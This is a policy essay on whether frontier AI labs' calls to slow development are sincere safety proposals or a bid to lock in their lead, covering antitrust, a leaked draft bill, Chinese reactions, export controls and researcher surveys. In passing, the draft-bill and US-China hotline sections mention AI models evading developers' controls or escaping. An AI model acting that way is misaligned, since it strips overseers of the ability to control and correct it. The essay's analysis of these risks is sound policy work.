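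Lawmakers can exempt small companies from rules, and in several cases they have. California's SB 53, a law on transparency at frontier developers, has exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies, and Anthropic praised those exemptions when it endorsed the bill. The discussion draft of a federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan added a revenue threshold to its definition of a frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more generally that such rules should depend on the company, for instance on its annual spending on AI research, rather than on the particular model.

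The safety framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 uses both kinds of threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The article lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as covered, and Meta as possibly covered. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance, but with these thresholds the framework would not apply to an ordinary start-up.

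The thresholds don't fully answer the charge. A company challenging Anthropic at the frontier will probably have to spend more than $1 billion, so the rules would start to apply to it just as it became a serious competitor. By then the cost of audits would hardly matter, since the hypothetical $20 million from earlier is 2% of a $1 billion research budget. A power to refuse or delay approval would matter much more, because a challenger that waits six months may miss its chance. The lock-in charge is therefore most plausible when officials have wide discretion over new models and the leader is already selling an approved one.

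A rule can also restrict the leader most and still preserve its lead. If every company had to stop where it is, Anthropic would give up more progress than a company that was struggling anyway, but it would still be ahead.

### Whether laboratories may lawfully agree to slow down

When Sacks spoke of a cartel, he was making a different accusation from capture. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they produce, usually to raise prices. It works only if outsiders can't supply what its members hold back. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to slow down and nobody else had to, the companies behind them would gain ground, as the catch-up charge predicts. To lock in their lead, the three would need a law that bound the others too, or another obstacle to the others' progress, such as a shortage of chips.

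The legal problem arises even if the companies have good motives. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines it under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

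How much risk the companies would run depends on how firmly they committed themselves. Felstead works through the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

- If each laboratory decides for itself, even under public pressure, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might see through the separate contracts.
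- If the laboratories sign a formal agreement with one another, they risk automatic condemnation.

Commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that the companies had an agreement.

A safety defense might not help. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But companies would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement decisions. Those risks could deter a pause that the courts would eventually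 have allowed.

Sacks was therefore wrong to suggest that the companies are pretending to have an antitrust problem, though he was right that no company needs an exemption to slow down alone. In his September essay, Amodei said it would help for the government to "mediate or at least enable" the companies' discussions. The Patriot Post treats this remark as the strongest evidence for Sacks's case, but it is roughly what a cautious lawyer would have told Amodei to say. Mediation might not protect the companies, because a friendly administration cannot stop customers or states from suing.

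Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed certain capability thresholds, developers would be obeying a law instead of conspiring, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. A more modest step would be new guidance on when a pause would get a full hearing instead of automatic condemnation. This could come from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Felstead opposes any general exemption for AI companies and wants conditions strict enough that they can't use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

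Competitors may, however, lobby together for a law. In the coal case, the Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence officials do not break the antitrust laws, even if the aim is to eliminate competition. Asking Congress is therefore the one safe way for laboratories to seek a binding joint halt. Companies that want to capture their regulator would also ask Congress, so we cannot tell from the request alone which kind of company is making it, and the text of the law they ask for is better evidence.

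### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess the companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the company they were checking, if the amount didn't depend on the result. They would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

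The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators.

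The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, and similar laws in New York and Illinois. It would leave laws on child safety and civil rights in place, but state legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no official standards. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer,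 its users and the public, but not how leaving it available might harm the public. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could tighten the rules. However, Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language for congressional offices that wanted to see it, and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to revise the section on state law and said that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government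 should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court.

These terms don't fit the lock-in charge well. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want expensive audits, demanding standards and hard-to-get licences. Critics complained that this draft had cheap audits, no official standards and no licences. The FRONTIER Act would have served Anthropic better if it had wanted to burden its competitors.

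The draft fits a different kind of self-interest, because if it protects Anthropic's lead, it does so by making a halt less likely. In June the White House had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market for a couple of weeks. The draft would make it harder for officials to do something similar, although Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, wrote that "Anthropic is more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Weak blocking powers most help the company with the most capable models, because officials are likely to want to block those first, and its rivals could catch up during the ban.

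Carney's version of the charge is stronger, because a leading company had written its own rules and offered them to Congress. Overriding the state laws would help companies that operate nationwide, mostly large ones, because small developers are often already exempt from those laws. Erickson had suspected Anthropic of preferring audits to legal liability, which would cost Anthropic more than it would cost a start-up. But according to Cimino, the draft leaves companies' liability under state common law in place.

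Critics have also accused Anthropic of self-interest for taking opposing positions on state AI laws. Reason accused Amodei of trying to reduce competition when he defended the states' right to regulate AI in 2025. In 2026, when Anthropic proposed overriding some state laws, Hashim saw business interests winning out over safety. These were different critics, and either may be right, but anyone who counts both positions as evidence of regulatory capture should be able to say what Anthropic could have proposed instead.

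The draft contained none of Amodei's plan for slowing the frontier. Cimino said those ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation. A bill that used them to limit the speed of frontier development would be a better test of the lock-in charge. The result would depend largely on whether a company well below the frontier needed permission to approach it.

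## Beijing's charge that an American slowdown would keep China behind

Chinese critics apply the lock-in charge to countries, arguing that Americans who call for a slowdown want China to stay behind. State media made this charge much more openly than the Chinese government did, and most of the academics who made it were speaking to state media.

### Who made the charge

The foreign ministry responded on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a briefing that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese version in Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) has a phrase closer to "spreading threat narratives" instead of "fear-mongering". Guo was answering a question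 about American companies that call China's AI a threat to the United States, so he was objecting to that description of China. In the reported remarks, he did not reject a slowdown or accuse anyone of using one to lock in a lead.

The commerce ministry was harsher, accusing the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". Stan presented this criticism as a response to Amodei, but ABC News tied it to an American government advisory from the week before that accused Chinese developers of distilling American models.

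The Global Times made the full charge in an editorial on 13 September. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the editorial's claim that Amodei's true agenda was to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of global governance. The newspaper also argued that excluding China would make it more likely that somebody loses control of AI. This is plausible if developers in the two countries stop learning from each other's accidents.

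Three days later the newspaper published Qi's article, in which several experts argued that "slow down" and "no moratorium" both served a single American policy of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, told Qi that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down". He predicted that no American company would itself slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade thought the companies needed a face-saving excuse because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

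A longer article, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), repeated much of the American argument about regulatory capture, including Sacks's accusations and Stigler's theory, and counted China among the victims. Liu Dian of Fudan University predicted that testing and audits would "slow competitors more than the leaders themselves". The reporters also pointed to Anthropic's spending on compute, including a $45 billion agreement with the data-centre company Nscale, as a sign that it did not intend to slow down. This is weak evidence, since a company needs compute to serve customers as well as to train new models.

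Other academics focused on Anthropic's commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheap Chinese open-weight models, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times report reprinted by People's Daily Online. Liu Shaoshan, a roboticist in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that once people believe AI will decide the future of nations, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. A state newspaper chose these experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese academics in general think.

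The claim that both American positions are one policy is half right. Trump and Amodei both want to keep the American lead, but they disagree about how fast American laboratories should move. That disagreement matters to China, which could gain ground on slower rivals. If racing and slowing both count as containment, no change in American companies' pace could count against the charge. Only a change in how the United States treats China, above all on chips, could count against it.

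### Why Amodei asked for a slowdown and chip controls together

Amodei said openly that he wanted to keep China behind, which gave his Chinese critics direct evidence for their charge. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger", and he combined his call for restraint with demands for chip controls. In the most damaging passage, which People's Daily Online quotes, he predicted that these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, when he expects AI to matter most to geopolitics.

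He joins the two policies because he thinks that if American companies slowed and China overtook them, the world would have exchanged one grave danger for another. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. His answer for now is chip controls, since they slow China without its consent. He also accepts that pacing will eventually have to be global and will need China's cooperation. Anthropic had argued in May that the United States would negotiate best from a position of strength.

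Anthropic wanted to keep China behind long before it wanted a slowdown. In February 2025, Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, asked Amodei how someone who had warned about races could support export controls. Amodei replied that the two "aren't really opposed" and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic in the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

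This history supports the Chinese critics' claim that preserving the lead is a settled aim of Anthropic, but not the idea that the slowdown is a disguise for that aim. The company had pursued it openly for years, and slowing American laboratories makes it harder to achieve.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, said Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that he needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Lizzi Lee of the US-based Asia Society said Beijing would ask, if the United States restricts China's compute and also wants its help on safety, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

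The two aims can be consistent. Rivals often negotiate limits while they compete, and Washington could offer to relax its export controls in return for Chinese restraint. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on China's main AI conference, suggests that such an offer would interest Beijing. Export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese companies had replaced tariffs as the main grievance, and the goodwill gesture Chinese participants requested most was taking companies off the blacklist. But Amodei presents the controls as a way to preserve the lead, and Washington can't keep them for that purpose if it trades them away. If the controls stay whatever China does, all China gets for slowing down is a lower risk of disaster. That might satisfy a government that shared Amodei's fears, but one that doubted them would have little reason to accept.

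### The same slowdown without export controls

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and its laboratories then work at half speed for two years. They make as much progress as they would have made in 12 months at the old pace. The result depends on what happens to China:

- If China continues at full speed, it makes 24 months' worth of progress and finishes four months ahead.
- If export controls halve China's speed as well, the United States is still eight months ahead.
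- If the controls cut China to a quarter of its speed, it makes six months' worth of progress and the American lead grows to 14 months.

On its own, then, the American slowdown would favour China. For the lead to widen, as Amodei predicts, the controls must slow China more than the United States slows itself. China would gain less if its companies depend on distilling American models, but the plan would still depend heavily on the controls. Parrack, who believes the United States has room to slow down, treats the possibility that the controls might fail as one of the main objections to doing so.

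The answer changes if China agrees to slow down too. If both countries ran at half speed for the same two years, China would finish eight months behind, as it started, whether or not the United States restricted its chips. Beijing could fairly complain that such an agreement preserved the American lead, but not that it widened the lead. Some American supporters of a slowdown want something like this. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, makes reciprocal Chinese restraint a condition of slowing frontier AI development.

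The Chinese charge is therefore a reasonable description of Amodei's whole package, but it is the export controls, not the slowdown, that would keep China behind. The United States could tighten those controls without slowing its own companies.

### Whether export controls are a halt on one party

Export controls are a halt in the broad sense if their purpose is to slow another country's AI development, as Amodei says it is. Unlike a pause, they do not limit the size of model a Chinese laboratory may train, and a laboratory can carry on if it finds other chips or uses its existing ones more efficiently. They also do not require China's agreement or inspectors in Chinese data centres, though the United States does need to catch smugglers.

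It is hard to measure how much the controls slow China. The Asia Society account describes the shortage of compute as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese laboratories have reorganised their work around the shortage, though they still want more high-end chips. One result is that their staff spend time adapting models to Chinese-made chips when they could have been improving the models. This does slow the laboratories, but it doesn't come close to stopping them. The slowdown will probably weaken as Chinese chips get better, and Amodei needs it to last for three to five years.

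Whether Amodei's plan would hurt China depends on what would happen without it. The United States already restricted chip sales before he proposed pacing frontier AI development, and would presumably continue to do so if no slowdown were agreed. Compared with that outcome, the plan would hurt China by tightening the controls but help it by slowing American laboratories. Critics who count all the existing controls among the slowdown's harms to China are overstating their case.

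Beijing could make a better argument about the future. If American laboratories slowed down and relied on export controls to keep their lead, lifting the controls would become much more dangerous for Washington than it is now, so a temporary restriction could become permanent. Beijing would then have good reason to oppose an American slowdown, even though the slowdown by itself would help Chinese companies catch up.

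### Chinese researchers who worry about AI

Five researchers at Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai considered Anthropic's June call for a coordinated pause more carefully. Their paper, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), explains at length why self-improving AI might outrun the institutions meant to govern it. They cite METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every four months. They also report the doubts of the American critics Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who think Anthropic exaggerated how close self-improvement is. The researchers understand the proposal as requiring both the United States and China to take part.

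They doubt that it could work. Like Anthropic, they think secret training would be hard to detect. They add that no independent body exists to check on laboratories, and that AI might go through several generations while governments negotiated a treaty. They see another obstacle in the US Defense Department's agreement in May with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks, where outsiders can hardly inspect it. They are suspicious of Anthropic too. It filed confidentially to sell shares three days before it called for a pause, and released two new models five days after. It had also reportedly sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use its AI and design offensive cyber operations, which a Chinese official could reasonably find awkward in a company proposing mutual restraint.

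The Fudan researchers warn that a pause could become a tool of competition between states, but most of their objections are about verification and commercial motives. The reaction in September may have been different because Anthropic's request had changed. In June it wanted laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and in September Amodei wanted democracies to slow down while they held China back. The difference may also be due to who was responding, since university researchers can be more measured than a Global Times editorial.

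Other Chinese organisations work openly on AI safety. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes how Concordia AI, based in China, publishes in Chinese and English safety and capability scores for 47 frontier models, including scores for the risk of losing control.

A Chinese engineer can also fear the AI race and still distrust the Americans who want to slow it. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, who expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year. He keeps working on it because other companies would build the same models without him, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which he compares to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. However offensive the comparison, Liu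 is reasoning much as Amodei does about China. Both think the race is dangerous but that losing it to the wrong people would be worse.

Readers in China's technology community overwhelmingly supported Liu, and some dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism. Zhang thinks Chinese analysts often fail to see how sincerely Americans like Amodei hold their beliefs, because they look for commercial interests or a coordinated plot. She also reports that Chinese technologists, who used to feel they had a lot in common with their American counterparts, are starting to attribute everything to hostility towards China. Once they do, the more alarming a warning about AI from Anthropic is, the more it sounds to them like an argument for containment. They also discount Anthropic's evidence because of its source, even when it might otherwise persuade a Chinese laboratory to be careful.

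### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in late September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. It reported no major breakthroughs. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that Chinese state media had confirmed the channel. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it might threaten humanity.

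The hotline was probably easy to agree on because it does not set either country back in developing AI. A government can report that an AI agent has escaped without slowing its laboratories or giving up any chips. The hotline could also reduce the danger that the Global Times had described, of the two countries developing AI with no knowledge of each other's failures, but it does not commit either country to restraint.

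On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only as a verifiable global freeze that included China. This would give Beijing the power to refuse, which it lacked in September. China would also have to stop while it was behind, so its negotiators would have good reason to demand chips, or something equally valuable, in return.

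## The reply that the suspected motives do not fit the facts

Critics of Amodei's plan, both American and Chinese, often infer his motive from who would benefit. Three American writers disputed that inference in the autumn of 2026. The economists Alex Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen, of the blog Marginal Revolution, argued that regulatory capture is the wrong explanation for what the AI companies are doing. The blogger Scott Alexander went further and called every version of the corporate-plot story false. Cowen also offered his own explanation, in which he concedes more to the critics than Alexander does.

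### Why a captured industry would not ask for a pause

Tabarrok made his case in *What Regulatory Capture Actually Looks Like*, and Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agreed with him that the standard model does not apply. That model predicts that firms will seek rules that keep newcomers out or cost rivals more than themselves. A pause fits the prediction badly, for reasons that follow from the theory itself:

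1. Firms that capture a regulator go on selling and expanding while the regulator holds others back.
2. A pause at the frontier stops the firms at the frontier and leaves those below it free to continue.
3. A firm that wanted capture would therefore ask for something else.

The airlines that the Civil Aeronautics Board protected from newcomers, for example, kept flying.

The first step is too general, because some industries have asked the state to limit their own output. In the 1930s many of the larger oil producers in Texas wanted a state commission to ration how much each well could pump, since a glut had ruined the price. This was a cartel enforced by the state, and it suited firms hurt by competing with one another. The argument about capture therefore counts against the idea that a pause is a barrier to entry, but not against the idea that it is a truce between the leaders. The argument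 also applies only to a pause. Amodei asked for evaluators, common standards and speed limits, and permanent rules of that kind could eventually burden newcomers even if a short stop would not.

### Whether researchers without a company are as worried

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three motives that critics attribute to the companies: advertising the power of their products, distracting people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, and seeking regulatory capture. His first argument against all three is that experts with no company to promote are just as concerned. If the companies had invented the danger for profit, people who don't share in the profit would have no reason to believe in it.

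His main evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace that has periodically questioned AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 results. All participants had published at leading AI venues, and according to Alexander, most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless, and 72% wanted safety research to be a higher priority.

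The wording of such questions affects the answers, though not by much. In the 2023 round, each of the 2,778 participants received one of three versions of the extinction question. One asked about future AI advances in general, another asked about humans failing to control advanced AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, put the risk at roughly one in ten or more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds a broader question about extremely bad outcomes, which every participant also answered. It gives a median of 5% for three of the four questions and 10% for the other. So the typical researcher in 2023 thought catastrophe was unlikely but far from negligible. Worried people might have been keener to take part, but the organisers checked for this kind of bias and found that most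 groups responded at similar rates.

These figures show that concern is common outside the companies, but not that it is equally strong there, because company staff were not asked the same question. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) compares the two groups, using interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier laboratories. Fear of explosive growth motivates most of the 2026 proposals, so on this point the insiders may be more worried. This may be because they know more, since 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems increasingly to themselves. It may instead be because they find it easier to believe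 in a technology they are paid to build.

Many of the surveyed researchers are also not experts on the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning know little about the core ideas of AI safety. This makes the surveys weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is, but it hardly affects Alexander's argument about motive, because a badly informed professor has no more to gain from a false alarm than a well-informed one.

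The extinction questions also don't cover what anyone should do. A newer survey comes closer to that. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But a researcher can want a slowdown and still think that Amodei's version serves Amodei's interests.

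Alexander adds people who gave something up. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably also giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Geoffrey Hinton, whom Alexander counts as unaffiliated, also belongs in this group because he worked at Google until he resigned to speak freely. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. These are hand-picked cases, and people who leave a laboratory without being alarmed rarely make the news, but the cases do show that acting on a fear of AI can cost people money.

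Alexander's evidence shows that the companies did not make the argument up, but it does not show that any particular executive is sincere. In Yandle's story, the bootleggers benefited from a moral argument that the Baptists believed.

### What Amodei said before he had a company

Alexander's next argument is about the executives themselves, and most of his evidence concerns Amodei. The earliest item is a 62-page record of a discussion on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei debated strategy with several people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. At the time, Amodei did not work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

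By July 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide, and that he hoped organisations that joined later could be made to "cooperate as well". That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Alexander quotes the New Yorker's account of a presentation in which Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, didn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money and win.

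Hedley's presentation is better evidence of motive than the 2013 discussion. The idea resembles what Amodei asked for in 2026, and Hedley put it to colleagues in private, where it could not impress customers or regulators. OpenAI was then behind Google DeepMind, so a coalition might have helped it catch up, but Brockman, who cared a great deal about winning, apparently saw no such advantage.

So Amodei did not invent his fear to sell Anthropic's products, but he could still be using it selectively. Commercial interest can influence which sincere beliefs an executive acts on, and when. Amodei has worried about superintelligence for at least 13 years, but he asked the industry to slow down in the year when his company was in front. He says he did so because of what the models could now do, while critics attribute the timing to his company's lead. The record from 2013 and 2017 fits both explanations.

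One would also expect early statements from almost anyone who founds an AI company. In 2013 few people thought AI might become powerful enough to endanger humanity, and those who did were more likely than others to build it, whether from fear, ambition or both.

### Whether the plot would be a foolish one

Alexander also says that corporate plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Companies don't usually attract customers by telling them that the product could kill everyone. A company that wants to be left alone also doesn't ask for the government to have the power to block its products, as Amodei did in June. Axios noted that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, so he was probably not just trying to get ahead of rules that were coming anyway. The risk was real, as the White House blocked two of Anthropic's models that same month.

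But AI companies could profit from a halt. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, argues that the companies lose money with every new customer and lose more with each generation of their products. He summarises their way out as "If you can't impose switching costs, just eliminate the competition." He illustrates the post with the Red Queen's race from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. If each company has to pay for ever more expensive models just to keep its customers, they could all gain by stopping together. The tobacco industry provides a precedent. American cigarette companies put up little resistance to the ban on broadcast advertising that began in 1971, and it spared them an expensive contest for one another's smokers.

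Thompson (2026) argues more mildly in *Frontier Overhangs* that pacing may be sincere but would also be strategically useful, because it would give the frontier laboratories time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models create. In discussions of AI, an overhang is usually ability or resources that have built up faster than anyone has put them to use. A laboratory could spend a slow year turning its models' existing abilities into products that people will pay for.

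A halt would therefore not be as bad for business as Alexander implies. Doctorow's account fits a company with growing losses, though, and Anthropic had just reported two profitable quarters when it proposed the slowdown. Either benefit would also last only if the halt bound nearly everyone, since customers would otherwise move to the companies that carried on. Thompson's point is compatible with complete honesty, as he says. Alexander's argument works against the cruder stories, especially the one that warnings of extinction are an advertising campaign. It is still the weakest of the three, because a halt can be commercially useful and executives sometimes adopt foolish plans.

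### Cowen's explanation: each leader wants to win

Cowen accepts that the executives are sincere but doubts that safety is what they care about most. He relies on Kevin Roose's forthcoming book *The AGI Chronicles*, which describes the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. All three men already have plenty of money, so greed explains little of what they do.
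2. Each believes that the others cannot be trusted with extremely powerful AI.
3. Each therefore sincerely thinks that the world would be best served if his own company won the race.
4. So each worries about safety, but worries even more about somebody else winning.

If Cowen is right, sincerity does not guarantee that a proposal is fair. An executive who honestly believes that his own victory would be good for humanity will tend to think that a rule favouring his company makes the world safer. Alexander's evidence of early warnings and years of concern would look the same in that case. The lock-in charge can therefore be correct about the effect of a halt even if nobody plotted anything. Cowen's own point is directed at people who cite the executives as authorities on the danger. He says the executives really believe that "who gets it is the most important thing of all".

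His explanation does not easily fit the reaction to Amodei's September essay. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the slowdown, though it was proposed by the rival in the lead. If they cared most about winning, we would expect them to resist a plan that might preserve Anthropic's lead. Perhaps they thought that a slowdown would help them catch up, or that nothing would come of it and agreeing would do them no harm. But an account of their motives that can explain both support and opposition needs other evidence.

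Cowen thinks that spending on compute is that evidence. For all the talk of a pause, he wrote in September, the race to invest in compute was continuing and even intensifying, and any theory that doesn't explain this is failing. He is right that buying chips reveals more than writing essays. It is less clear what it reveals, since several kinds of company would buy them:

- One that has no intention of slowing down.
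- One that would like everybody to slow down but doubts that they will, and doesn't want to be left behind.
- One that needs the chips to serve its customers and run safety research, both of which would continue during a pause in training.
- One that is paying for data centres it ordered long before anybody proposed a slowdown.

*Against SURA* (2026) describes a strategy for companies worried about AI's dangers. Alexander thinks the best outcome is a global pause. If that fails, the companies that take the danger seriously should be as far ahead as possible, pause together when AI is on the brink of superintelligence, and "burn the lead" on research into making it safe. A company following this strategy would buy as many chips as it could afford, and so would a company that had never considered safety.

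Details of the spending would be more informative than the total. A company that expected or hoped for a halt might negotiate the right to cancel contracts if governments agreed on one, or to move the capacity from training to serving customers. It might also support a legal limit on how much compute anyone could use for training. A company that did not mean what it said about a pause would have no reason to pay for those contract terms.

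Critics made a similar objection to the July statement by laboratory employees. According to The AI Daily Brief, they complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could in theory stop itself. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone falls behind and changes nothing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, weakens this answer by proposing a pause that a company would define for itself and end if nobody followed, with its researchers moving to alignment and product work in the meantime. A company that rejected even this could not complain that it was being asked to give up competing permanently. But Irving also points out that the company would have to decide whether to resume based on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' reactions, which companies seldom do. A refusal might therefore come from ordinary corporate caution.

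### What opponents of a halt have at stake

Reason advised scepticism whenever the head of an established company calls for more regulation. The same scepticism should apply to people who call for less. A halt might restrict LeCun's company. Andreessen and Ng invest in start-ups, and Sacks came to the White House from venture capital. Chip makers would lose sales if training slowed, and Meta could lose its open-weight strategy. Trump and Johnson rejected a slowdown seven weeks before the midterm elections, when a fall in technology shares would have been especially unwelcome. The non-profits that want a halt have interests too, since their funding and influence depend on people taking the danger seriously.

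A company can also both seek and resist regulation. OpenAI asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but it had already lobbied the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" category, which carries the strictest duties under the EU's AI law.

None of these interests makes an argument wrong. China would gain on an American laboratory that stopped alone whether or not Johnson had an election to win. But the interests matter when somebody attacks the other side's motives, because an accusation of capture is itself a useful lobbying tool. Suppose a company wants to defeat a safety rule. If it argues that the rule is unnecessary, people who distrust large companies may not believe it. But if a larger competitor supports the rule, the company can call the rule a gift to that competitor. The people who most distrust corporate power, who would normally favour regulation, may then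 oppose the rule. This tactic, sometimes called reverse regulatory capture, works because real capture is common and because the accuser does not have to discuss what the rule says.

Warnings about regulatory capture can even lead to capture, if a company uses them to talk legislators out of a useful safety rule. Safety is the first of the regulatory goals that Wei and colleagues think capture could hinder, and such a company has captured legislators just as much as one that obtains a licensing system to shut out its rivals.

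One way to judge such an accusation is to ask what the accuser wants instead. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and he cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause. His criticism supports stricter regulation, which no company using the tactic would want. Sacks has made the accusation against state laws, a federal approval system and the companies' own proposed framework. An opponent of regulation in general would do the same, though Sacks could still be right in each case.

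### Three tests applied to Musk and Amodei

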